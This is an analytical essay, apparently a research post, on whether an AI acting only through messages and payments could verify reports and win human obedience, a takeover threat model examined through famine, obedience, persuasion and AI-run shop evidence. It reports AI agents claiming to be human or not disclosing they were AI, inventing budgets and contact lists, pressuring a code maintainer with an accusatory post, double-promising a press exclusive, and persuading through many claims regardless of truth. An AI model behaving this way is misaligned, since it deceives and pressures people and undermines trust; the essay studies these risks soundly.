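He and Wu studied how fear affected these reports. In 1957 and 1958, the party punished nearly half a million people as "rightists", many of them officials who had criticised its policies. Across about 1,400 counties, He and Wu found that officials exaggerated harvests more where the party had punished more people. The counties with more punishments also gave up more grain and had more famine deaths.

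Counties with heavy purges may have differed in other ways, so He and Wu also looked at when the Communists captured each county in the civil war. Counties that happened to be captured later had more purge victims and higher famine mortality, which makes it more likely that the purge itself was a cause of the deaths.

In the model above, a bigger punishment makes the agent more careful not to get caught. But he can do that either by doing the job or by faking the evidence better, and if the job is impossible, he can only fake the evidence. Beijing's grain targets for counties all seem to have been unrealistically high. Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, estimate that a target one standard deviation higher led to 18 more deaths per thousand people in 1960.

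The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a more general form of this problem in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, a chapter of his 1998 book on the economics of dictatorship. The more people fear a dictator, the less they tell him what they think, so he can't distinguish his supporters from people pretending to support him. Wintrobe's example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing and won the musical contests he entered, but had no way to find out whether anybody had enjoyed his performance.

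The dictator's dilemma may be less dangerous than it sounds. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) points out that heavy repression hides a ruler's unpopularity from his opponents too, so they don't know whether anyone would join them. But his opponents' ignorance doesn't help him check whether his officials have carried out an order.

### Killings that apparently never happened

Ross Ulbricht is the closest modern example of a digital-only commander. He ran the drug market Silk Road under the name Dread Pirate Roberts and dealt with many of his workers only through messages. In *United States of America v. Ulbricht*, the appeals judge Lynch (2017) summarises what prosecutors told the jury about Ulbricht's attempts to have people killed.

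In March 2013, a Silk Road user threatened to publish the names and addresses of the site's customers. According to the prosecutors, Ulbricht paid another user, Redandwhite, $150,000 in bitcoins to kill him, and received what looked like a photograph of the body. He then paid Redandwhite $500,000 to kill four more people. Investigators found no evidence that any of the five killings took place. The government theorized that Redandwhite had tricked Ulbricht.

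An expert witness traced all five payments to bitcoin wallets on Ulbricht's laptop, so prosecutors had a record of them to use in court. Ulbricht's only evidence that the killings had happened was a picture and the word of the person he was paying.

No court convicted Ulbricht of arranging a murder. The New York jury found him guilty in 2015 of seven offences, including drug trafficking, money laundering and conspiring to hack computers, but the alleged killings were not among the charges. At sentencing, the judge found by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that he had commissioned the five murders and believed they would happen. She sentenced him to life in prison, and the appeals court upheld the sentence. Ulbricht did not challenge her finding about the murders on appeal, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in Techdirt's *Appeals Court Upholds Life Sentences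 For Silk Road Mastermind* (2017).

Federal prosecutors in Maryland separately accused him of trying to have a sixth person killed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Superseding Indictment* (2013) alleges that he agreed to pay a supposed drug smuggler $80,000, half in advance, to kill a Silk Road employee. It also alleges that he asked for "proof of death" on video, or in pictures if a video was impossible. The smuggler was an undercover federal agent who sent him staged photographs.

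These charges never came to trial. Prosecutors dropped them in July 2018 and cannot bring them again, according to *Smeared With False Allegations of Murder-for-Hire*, a page on the website of the campaign for Ulbricht's release. The campaign denies the allegations, and the employee, Curtis Green, has said he doesn't believe them. The undercover agent, Carl Force, went to prison for crimes he committed during the investigation. President Trump pardoned Ulbricht in January 2025.

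Ulbricht had also paid Force $50,000 for information from a corrupt government employee who did not exist. On the day of Ulbricht's arrest, a federal agent using a staff member's account asked him to log in and look at some messages. Silk Road's users could check Ulbricht's digital signature to confirm that a post came from him. But a signature shows only who sent a message, and even a genuine employee can send a false report.

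Ulbricht did see through one trick. When someone demanded $250,000 to keep his identity secret, he dismissed the threat as bogus, presumably because the blackmailer had named the wrong man, a mistake Ulbricht could spot because he already knew the right answer.

His case is only one example, and a biased one. People whose hired killers carried out the murder, and who got away with it, don't appear in court documents, so we can't tell from his case how often orders like these succeed.

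### Checking from a distance

Mao and Ulbricht had far fewer ways to check reports than a well-equipped principal has today. In 2022, for example, the economist Luis Martínez compared countries' official growth figures with satellite images of their lights at night. Without needing anyone in those countries to admit to lying, he estimated that autocracies overstate their growth by about a third.

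Automatic instruments can also replace reports from local officials. When China automated its air pollution monitors, reported levels of PM10, small particles in the air, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, according to *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone et al., 2022). The air is unlikely to have become that much dirtier just as each city's new monitors came on, so the earlier figures were probably too low. Reported pollution rose in more than 70% of the cities, according to the American Economic Association, so the problem was probably not limited to a few dishonest officials.

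An AI could also read far more than any human ruler. Philip II could not have compared every tax return in Peru with every ship's cargo, but thousands of copies of an AI might do something like it. A harvest twice the normal size needs about twice as many sacks, carts and barns. An official who invents such a harvest also has to fake the records of these, and persuade the railway and the sack factory to report matching figures.

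Extra witnesses help in a similar way. If three witnesses are each right nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. The AI could pay one stranger to photograph the warehouse roof in Bristol after heavy rain and another to do it the next day, without telling either about the other. But three witnesses who agree on a story beforehand are no better than one. Thousands of copies of the AI reading the provincial reports of 1958 would have had the same problem if the officials who wrote them all had the same reason to lie.

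How well checking works also depends on what the AI wants to know.

| Outcome | Evidence a remote principal can get | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A payment arrived | Bank or blockchain records | The recipient may not be who he claims to be |
| A programmer wrote some software | The software itself, which the principal can run | It may contain a hidden flaw |
| A parliament passed a law | Official records and many independent news reports | Officials may not enforce it |
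| A builder finished a bridge | Satellite images, and later the traffic | The builder may have used too little steel |
| A guard kept a door locked all night | The guard's log, or a camera | The camera may have missed something |
| Someone carried out a secret crime | Photographs, or the criminal's word | All of it may be fake |
| An ally is loyal | What he says and has done so far | He may be waiting for a better offer |

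The evidence is best when the result is digital, or when many people who don't work for the agent would notice if it were missing. It is worst for secret acts, because the people who carry them out try not to leave any, and for loyalty, which may not show until it matters. This is a problem for the idea that an AI could seize power through hired helpers, since a conspiracy depends on secret acts and loyalty.

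### Who owns the sensors

People can interfere with any camera or pollution monitor they can physically reach. In 2016 environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed gauze into the intakes of automatic air monitors, which kept working correctly but measured filtered air. A court later sent several of the officials to prison. A camera that digitally signs its pictures has a similar weakness, because the signature shows that nobody has altered the file but not that the camera is pointing at the right roof.

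In the model, tampering raises $f$, the share of checks that a fake fools. A principal can lower $f$ by using sensors whose owners have no connection with the agent. For example, a roofer in Bristol has little means of tampering with satellite images of the roof.

But the owners of a satellite can stop sharing its images. In March 2025, during the war with Russia, the US government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been providing. Ukraine still had its own drones and soldiers who could go and look. A digital-only AI in a conflict with a government might lose its images in the same way, and would then have to ask people near the front what they could see.

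## Would people obey orders they know come from an AI?

An AI could learn from a satellite image that nobody had mended the roof in Bristol, but it would still have to get the roofer to go back and do it. Its order would come from a distance and from a machine. Psychologists have studied how both factors affect obedience, though mostly in separate experiments.

### Orders from another room

Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on obedience at Yale in 1961 and 1962. He told volunteers they were helping with a study of punishment and learning. Each volunteer, as the "teacher", tested a "learner" in the next room on word pairs and was told to give him a stronger electric shock after every mistake. The shock panel had 30 levels, from 15 to 450 volts (Milgram 1963). The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but he complained more and more loudly, demanded to be let out at 150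 volts and eventually fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set replies, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on." Milgram counted people as obedient if they continued to 450 volts.

With the experimenter in the room, 25 of 40 people obeyed. When he went away and gave them a telephone number, 9 of 40 did. When he went away and left recorded instructions, 15 of 40 did.

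The telephone result often appears as 20.5%, but the count was 9 out of 40, which is 22.5%. Stephen Gibson's *The Obedience Experiments* (2019), for example, prints the wrong percentage beside the right count. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) checked the counts against Milgram's handwritten summary sheets and also has nine. Milgram left the version with recorded instructions out of his 1974 book, so many readers know only the more dramatic telephone result. But with 40 people in each group, the difference between 9 obeying by telephone and 15 obeying recorded instructions could easily be due to chance.

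In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram suggested that people found it hard to defy the experimenter to his face, partly because they didn't want to hurt his feelings. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, several people avoided an argument by pressing only the lowest switch while assuring him that they were raising the voltage. Milgram did not count them as obedient, but a commander who had only their reports would have. When people refused over the telephone, the experimenter could often get them to continue by returning to the laboratory.

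Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, each with only 20 or 40 people. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of them, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant defying the experimenter. Of the 740 people in the pooled data, 323, or 43.6%, obeyed fully. The researchers then estimated how much each feature of the set-up changed the odds of full obedience if the other features stayed the same. Distance from the experimenter multiplied the odds by $e^{-1.14}$, or about 0.32. If we apply this to the 62.5% who obeyed with him in the room, we get

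$$\frac{0.625}{0.375} \times 0.32 \approx 0.53, \qquad \frac{0.53}{1 + 0.53} \approx 35\%.$$

Distance cuts obedience by almost half, and a result this strong would be very unlikely if distance made no difference ($p = 0.003$). Clear orders mattered even more. When the experimenter told people to raise the voltage, 49% obeyed fully, but when he let them choose the level, only 12% reached the maximum. Social Science Space's summary of the analysis, *Research Ethics* (2014), concludes that obedience is strongest when authorities give specific orders, agree with one another and stay in close contact.

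There are good reasons to doubt some of the data. Many of Milgram's subjects seem to have suspected that the shocks weren't real, and tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four set replies. Haslam and colleagues could not correct for either problem. A subject who thought the shocks were fake might have gone to 450 volts out of politeness, and would have had less reason to be polite once the experimenter had left. Researchers also disagree about whether "obedience" is the right word. According to the Open University, one popular explanation is that people continued because they identified with the experimenter and his work.

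In a newer experiment, Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb, psychologists at SWPS University in Poland, avoided some of these problems by assigning 160 people to the different set-ups at random. According to Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024), 69 of 80 people followed every instruction with the experimenter in the room, compared with 59 of 80 when he was in another room. The gap is much smaller than Milgram's and only just statistically significant. For ethical reasons, the experiment stopped at 150 volts, the point where Milgram's learner first asked to be let out, so participants never faced most of the hard decisions.

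Doliński and Grzyb think people in these experiments are choosing between hurting the learner and disappointing the experimenter, who has paid them and wants his data. If they are right, an AI should be easier to refuse than a person, because few people worry about disappointing a program.

### Orders from a robot

In 2013, Derek Cormier and his co-authors at the University of Manitoba tested obedience to a robot with a task that was boring rather than cruel. They asked people to rename computer files by hand, in batches that grew into the thousands. Whenever someone tried to stop, either a man in a lab coat or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. In the man's group, 86% continued to the end, compared with 46% in the robot's group. The experiment had fewer than 30 participants, so these percentages are rough. Denise Geiskkovitch and her co-authors, including Cormier, again found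 in a 2016 follow-up that a robot could keep people working on a task they wanted to stop.

Polish researchers have since repeated the comparison. Konrad Maj and his colleagues reported in 2025 that 75% of people renaming files obeyed a human supervisor and 63% obeyed a robot. The people under the robot also renamed over a third fewer files. Many of them apparently found it easier to do less than to refuse, like the subjects who lied to Milgram's experimenter on the telephone. But in 2023, when Grzyb, Maj and Doliński ran a version of Milgram's study with a robot as the experimenter, 90% obeyed fully whether a robot or a person gave the orders. That version also stopped early, and a difference between groups is hard to detect when nearly everyone obeys.

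Making a robot look more important doesn't reliably make people more likely to do what it asks. In Faber, Grishko and colleagues' *A Matter of Height* (2025), a robotic table approached 44 students one at a time and asked them, on a tablet, to answer up to 300 questions for no reward. Those who met a 95 cm version answered more questions than those who met a 132 cm version, although people usually comply more with taller people than with shorter ones. The paper also cites a 2021 experiment by Saunderson and Nejat in which people were more willing to follow a robot presented as a peer than one presented as an authority.

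People may be more obedient when they think a robot knows something they don't. In 2016 researchers at Georgia Tech filled a corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm during what participants thought was an unrelated study. All 26 participants followed an "emergency guide robot" towards an exit they had never used, although some had just watched it lose its way. They had to decide quickly, and they probably assumed the university had put the robot there to help.

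### A pay cut for a single parent

An AI supervisor can be a program without a robot's body. The management researchers Lukas Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott studied instructions from such a program in four online experiments with 1,701 people. In three of them, people imagined they were human resources officers at a company in financial trouble and had to recommend a pay cut of up to $5,000 for an employee. They then heard from their supervisor, either a senior colleague or a program called CompNet, that the employee was a single parent who would probably miss more work than average, and that the cut should therefore be $4,151. After that, they made a final recommendation.

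The researchers measured how far people moved towards the instruction:

$$\text{adherence} = \frac{\text{final choice} - \text{first choice}}{\text{instruction} - \text{first choice}}$$

Someone who ignored the supervisor would score 0, and someone who adopted the supervisor's figure would score 1.

| Experiment | People | Adherence to human | Adherence to AI | Effect size ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
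| 1. Written instructions | 491 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2. Spoken instructions, with a basic or an advanced AI | 443 | 0.37 | 0.27 for both | 0.29 for both |
| 3. Spoken instructions, with a thoughtful or a less thoughtful human | 447 | 0.42 thoughtful, 0.26 less thoughtful | 0.27 | 0.44 against the thoughtful human; no significant difference from the other |
| 4. A bonus for a real person | 320 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

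The effect size is the gap between the groups divided by the typical spread within them, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In the first experiment, at each group's average adherence, a person who began with a cut of $1,000 would have ended at about $1,980 under the human and $1,760 under the AI. An effect size of 0.29 means that if we picked one person from each group at random, the one with the human supervisor would score higher about 58% of the time.

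In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants recommended a bonus of up to a dollar for a partner they believed to be an unemployed single parent. Their supervisor told them to recommend 8 cents. The gap between human and AI supervisors was about the same size as in the earlier experiments, so it doesn't seem to be limited to imagined scenarios.

The researchers think people resisted the AI because they saw it as less able to plan, think and feel. In the third experiment, people treated a human supervisor described as poor at planning and empathy much like the AI, which supports this explanation. The second experiment doesn't support it, because describing the AI as more powerful and capable of emotion didn't change adherence. An exploratory analysis of the first experiment also suggested that people who said they usually obey their bosses without argument were among those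 who adhered less with an AI, so a habit of obeying people may not carry over to machines.

Still, people adhered to the AI's instructions about two thirds to three quarters as much as to those of an ordinary or thoughtful human. It is unclear how much of this was obedience, because people often move towards a number they have just seen, and the study had no group that saw the same figure without a supervisor. Lanz and his colleagues also ran the study before chatbots became common in offices, and employees may react differently now.

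Experiments by Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and their co-authors found no such gap. They asked people to report a die roll that nobody else could see, and paid them more for higher numbers. People who first read advice encouraging them to lie did so more, and it made no difference whether a person or a language model had written the advice, even when they knew which. The most likely reason is that the advice gave them an excuse to do something profitable. People who recommended a pay cut for a single parent gained nothing by it, so it mattered more who was asking.

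### Keeping faith with a program

An AI without an official position would need allies who keep their promises to it. It couldn't sue a sign-maker who broke an agreement, for example, so it would have to rely on his goodwill or his hope of future business.

Jurgis Karpus and his co-authors measured people's goodwill toward AI in 2021, using games in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by exploiting the other. People played each game once, with either a human or an AI. When they expected their partner to cooperate, they were more likely to exploit an AI than a human, and they felt less guilty afterwards. Distrust doesn't explain this, because they expected the AI to cooperate about as often as a human would.

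This may depend partly on culture. In a follow-up published in 2025, Karpus and other colleagues found the same pattern in the United States but not in Japan, where people treated AI and human partners about equally well. An AI might therefore find loyal helpers more easily in some countries than in others.

One-off games leave out the prospect of future business, which an AI could offer its helpers. An AI can also pay in stages, so a helper who cheats gains only the latest instalment. This works for a roofer but less well for someone guarding a secret that the police would pay for, because he can earn more from one betrayal than the AI would pay him in a year.

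### The boss behind the software

Millions of people already take instructions from software at work. A ride-hailing app assigns a driver his next passenger, and a warehouse worker's scanner shows her which shelf to go to. Few of them think about whether a machine has the right to command them. They have agreed to work for a company that requires them to use the software and will stop paying them if they ignore it for long.

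Sometimes the software also starts the punishment. Documents from an American labour case, made public in 2019, described how Amazon's system tracked workers' speed at a warehouse in Baltimore and automatically generated warnings and dismissals. The warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in a little over a year. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system. But the system could dismiss a worker only because security staff would then stop admitting her and the payroll department would stop paying her.

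Workers also resist software covertly, as some of Milgram's subjects did when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. In 2019, Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington were switching off their apps at the same moment to make cars look scarce, then switching them back on when fares rose. A driver who did this alone would only have lost a customer, so they had to agree on a time, much as officers who want to disobey a president have to act together. The drivers could meet in the airport car park, where the software couldn't monitor their conversations.

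European law is meant to keep a person responsible for the most serious of these decisions. In 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled that Uber had dismissed several drivers by a largely automated process, with little more than symbolic human involvement. An EU directive on platform work, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. A manager who approves 200 closures an hour would technically satisfy such a rule, but the software would have most of the real authority.

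An Amazon employee who follows the scanner's instructions is still obeying the company, which could withdraw the software's power by sending staff a memo. The same is true of a haulage firm that lets a program set its drivers' routes.

### Ministers and directors

A few governments and companies have gone further and given AI systems official titles.

| AI system | Title | What it was supposed to do | Who could overrule it |
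|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL, Hong Kong, 2014 | Board member, according to the venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures | Assess investments | The partners, who had agreed not to invest without its approval |
| Aiden Insight, Abu Dhabi, 2024 | Board observer at International Holding Company | Analyse data for the directors | The directors, since it had no vote |
| Diella, Albania, 2025 | Minister for public procurement | Take over decisions on government contracts in stages | The prime minister |
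| SKAI, Kazakhstan, 2025 | Voting board member at Samruk-Kazyna, the state's investment fund | Analyse proposals and vote | The other directors, and the government that owns the fund |

Diella began in early 2025 as an assistant on the Albanian government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his cabinet and promised it would make public tenders free of corruption. But the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, rather than appointing Diella as it appointed human ministers. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional and banged on tables when the government played a video of Diella's avatar speaking to parliament.

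At the launch, the government did not explain how humans would supervise Diella. Since Rama was responsible for it, he could presumably have had it changed or switched off, and contracts would still need an official's signature. The agency that built Diella also controlled how it worked. In December 2025, prosecutors put that agency's director and her deputy under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case is not about Diella's decisions, but it shows the weakness of the promise, because even if software can't be bribed, the people who write its rules, choose its data and maintain it can be.

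SKAI's seat on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, which holds Kazakhstan's stakes in its railways, its national oil company and many other large businesses, gives it less power than it seems to. SKAI has one vote among several, and the prime minister chairs the board. If it voted against a pipeline that the government wanted, the human directors could outvote it, and if it kept winning, the government could change the board. SKAI also lacks the options of a human director in the minority, who can resign in protest, brief a journalist or call an old friend in the ministry.

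VITAL may have had the most influence of the four, although Hong Kong law did not recognise it as a director. The partners had promised one another not to invest in a company unless the program approved, so it had a veto as long as they kept the promise. They could have dropped the rule at any meeting, but any partner who wanted to would have had to persuade the others to trust his judgment over the program's.

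### In whose name?

Two less famous versions of Milgram's experiment come close to comparing an appointed commander with a self-appointed one. In both, the experimenter left the room and an actor posing as another "teacher" took over. When the experimenter had put the actor in charge of choosing the shock levels, 11 of 20 people obeyed him fully, almost the same proportion as obeyed the experimenter himself. When the actor had no such authority and suggested raising the voltage on his own initiative, 4 of 20 went along.

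Haslam and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the fact that the self-appointed man made suggestions rather than giving orders. His authority and his phrasing changed at once, and each group had only 20 people, so the data can't settle which explanation is right. Having an institution behind the experiment seems to have mattered more than the institution's reputation. When Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, under the name of an unknown research firm, 19 of 40 people still obeyed.

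Every machine in these studies was a stranger appointed by an institution. A university had placed the robot in the room, and the company in the pay-cut story had made CompNet a supervisor. The results therefore suggest that people will obey an AI speaking for a recognised institution somewhat less than a human in the same post, but often enough for it to run a warehouse. They provide almost no evidence about an AI that gives orders in its own name. To test that, researchers would need a program with no employer or sponsor to tell strangers what to do, without paying them or letting them assume that a university was behind it, and most people would probably ignore it.

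Applying the experiments to wars or coups is also risky. Before Milgram began, psychiatrists predicted that about one person in a thousand would go to 450 volts, and far more did, so what people say about orders they have never received is a poor guide to what they will do. Online volunteers earning a dollar had little to lose by disobeying CompNet. Milgram noted that his experimenter couldn't punish or reward anyone, and expected a general to have far more authority. Soldiers whose commander told them to follow a program might obey it more readily than any of these volunteers did, because the military police would arrest those who refused. But the soldiers would also have more reason to check whether the order was lawful and whether their commander still stood by it.

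People can stop obeying an order very quickly when another authority contradicts it. In one version of Milgram's experiment, two experimenters of equal rank began to disagree about whether to continue. Milgram reports that nobody gave a shock beyond that point. People could stop obeying an AI that speaks for an institution just as quickly if one of the institution's officials contradicted it.

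## What have AI systems obtained so far with messages and money?

Most obedience experiments last less than an hour, but some AI systems have had weeks or months to get what they could from real customers, employees and donors, using only messages and payments. In nearly every case, people had set up a lot for them beforehand.

### Running a shop

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests AI systems by putting them in charge of small businesses. In spring 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI called Mona. The company signed the lease and provided a budget, while Mona planned the menu, ordered stock and advertised for baristas on LinkedIn. The first headlines, such as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), were enthusiastic.

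By November the café had still not made a profit, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). Over the summer Mona stopped ordering fresh food after detecting that unsold pastries were being thrown away. The only thing left to eat was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper. Rubel Ali, a barista, said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and walked out. Mona presumably had figures for the waste, but sales records don't include customers who leave without buying anything.

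Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, opened that April. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by telephone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. It also interviewed and chose the staff, although Andon Labs is their legal employer. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one remarked that he couldn't see its face because its camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

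etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that a little over $60,000 of the budget was left after about five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for running the Anthropic model behind Luna. Luna had calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, but $20,000 over 150 days is only about $130 a day. Luna's prices can't have helped, since it asked $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report from a visitor who found no customers.

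Luna was also a very lenient boss. Staff were late 27 times without receiving a warning. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and needed a reminder. An employee told Pirate Wires, in *The First Human Fired by AI*, that it was the easiest job he'd ever had and called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity". Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna overlooked employment law.

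These results leave open whether an AI can run a profitable shop. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, has said that more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests, and plenty of shops run by people also lose money in their first few months. Painters and shop assistants worked for Luna, which supports the claim that an AI can get physical work done by paying for it, but Andon Labs had rented the shop and provided the money.

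Anthropic and Andon Labs had already run a similar trial in Anthropic's office, where an AI shopkeeper called Claudius sold snacks and branded goods to staff. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, sold metal cubes below cost and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic wrote in its first report, *Project Vend*, that it "would not hire Claudius". The second phase, described in a later report also called *Project Vend* (2025), went fairly well. Weeks in which Claudius lost money became rare after Anthropic gave it newer models and better tools, and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. People still stocked the fridges and approved every purchase.

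Anthropic's employees enjoyed seeing what they could talk Claudius into. One proposed a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius was ready to go ahead until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Anthropic had also appointed a second AI, Seymour Cash, as the shop's chief executive, to make Claudius more disciplined. Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a large group of colleagues had voted for a particular name. Claudius eventually announced that a man called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the people running the trial had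 to reinstate Cash. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later persuaded a version of Claudius in their newsroom to give away its entire stock.

In these trials, people mostly got the AI to act for them, which is the reverse of Hinton's worry that an AI could get people to act for it. Anthropic suspects that the models' training to be helpful was to blame, because they made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A model with different training might be much harder to exploit, but it would still need some way to check what strangers told it.

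### Changing minds

AI systems have been far more successful at changing people's opinions. The largest comparison so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covers four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

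In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell anyone whether their partner was human. They offered most of the human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

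| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | The tournament itself | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, on topics they chose | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | Two 4-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
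| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from comparing them with the AI in their own experiment. On the same basis, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching, though their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. No individual human beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

The AI seems to have won through speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the normal one. The claims did not have to be true, since the total number was a better predictor of how far people changed their views than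 the number of accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which were false.

The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion could also get people to give money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser and about 21 pence more after talking to the AI.

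Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

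This is strong evidence that an AI can out-argue skilled strangers by text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so the AI might have done nearly as well if people had known it was an AI. But the researchers paid people to take part, and an AI without someone to pay participants would first have to get a person's attention for 14 minutes.

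### What it costs to be persuaded

People lose nothing by changing an answer on a survey, and very little by giving away part of an unexpected pound. But people who could give an AI power, such as bank staff or prison guards, usually have a lot to lose if they do what it asks.

Suppose that an AI asks a finance clerk to make a payment which she thinks is proper with probability $p$. If she makes an improper payment, she will lose her job, which is worth £50,000 to her. If she refuses a proper one, she will have to apologise for the delay, which she would pay £500 to avoid. She should pay only if

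$$(1-p) \times 50{,}000 < p \times 500, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.99.$$

A persuader could raise her confidence from 80% to 93%, which would be impressive, and still receive nothing. If only pennies were at stake on both sides, the same increase might easily have changed her decision. She can also call her manager, whereas the people in the experiments had to decide after hearing only one side.

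An AI that could send millions of messages would need only a small share of people to give in. If one person in 10,000 did something reckless in response, conversations with a million people would lead 100 of them to do so. But few of those 100 would be finance clerks or prison guards, and many of the other 999,900 could warn their colleagues or the police.

Pressure can fail even when the target has little to lose by giving in. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a free program for drawing graphs, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. It is unclear how much the agent's owner was involved in this. Shambaugh still did not accept the code, and he wrote publicly about what had happened.

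### Getting people to turn up

Yudkowsky and Soares offer two gatherings as early examples of AI systems moving people in the physical world. One was for a storytelling evening in San Francisco, the other for a Halloween parade in Dublin that did not exist. The agents behind the storytelling evening belong to the AI Village, a project in which the organisation AI Digest gives agents computers and a shared chat room and lets the public watch.

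AI Digest set its agents a similar task in June 2026, this time with $1,000 and a week of help from an experienced event organiser, Larissa Schiavo. She found two possible venues, signed the rental agreement for the one they chose and did the shopping. The agents designed games, wrote the publicity and built web pages for guests to use. AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026) reports that more than 70 people said they would come and 15 did, though its summary was written by an AI and may contain mistakes. When one guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents confidently gave three different wrong answers about what it was.

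A fifth agent, Claude Fable 5, had tested the materials and built one of the games, but it missed the event. Anthropic had suspended all access to the model because of a US government export control order, and neither the guests nor the other agents could do anything about the suspension.

Software developers gathered in Manchester in April 2026 for an event that OpenClaw Manchester (2026) advertised as "entirely" the work of an AI agent called Gaskell. According to Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent*, three humans were overseeing Gaskell and six other agents. Gaskell had offered a journalist an exclusive story, but she learned by asking that it had offered the same exclusive to other reporters.

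The storytelling evening took place in June 2025. Four agents had chosen to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people, and 23 came. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents sent eight emails to venues in 26 days. One agent invented a budget, a phone and a mailing list of 93 people. All four spent four days looking for the list, although several humans told them it had never existed. Some websites required a phone number or proof of identity to open an account. AI Digest finally told the agents to choose a park instead of a venue.

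The agents did find their own host by asking for a volunteer on Twitter, which is how Schiavo first became involved. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo recalls going to the park with her own laptop and satellite internet connection, without confirmation that anything would happen. The slides she was supposed to present had arrived 22 minutes before the start. The agents got someone to do unpaid physical work for them by sending messages, which is the kind of help Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. However, she was curious about AI agents, and they asked for only an evening in a park.

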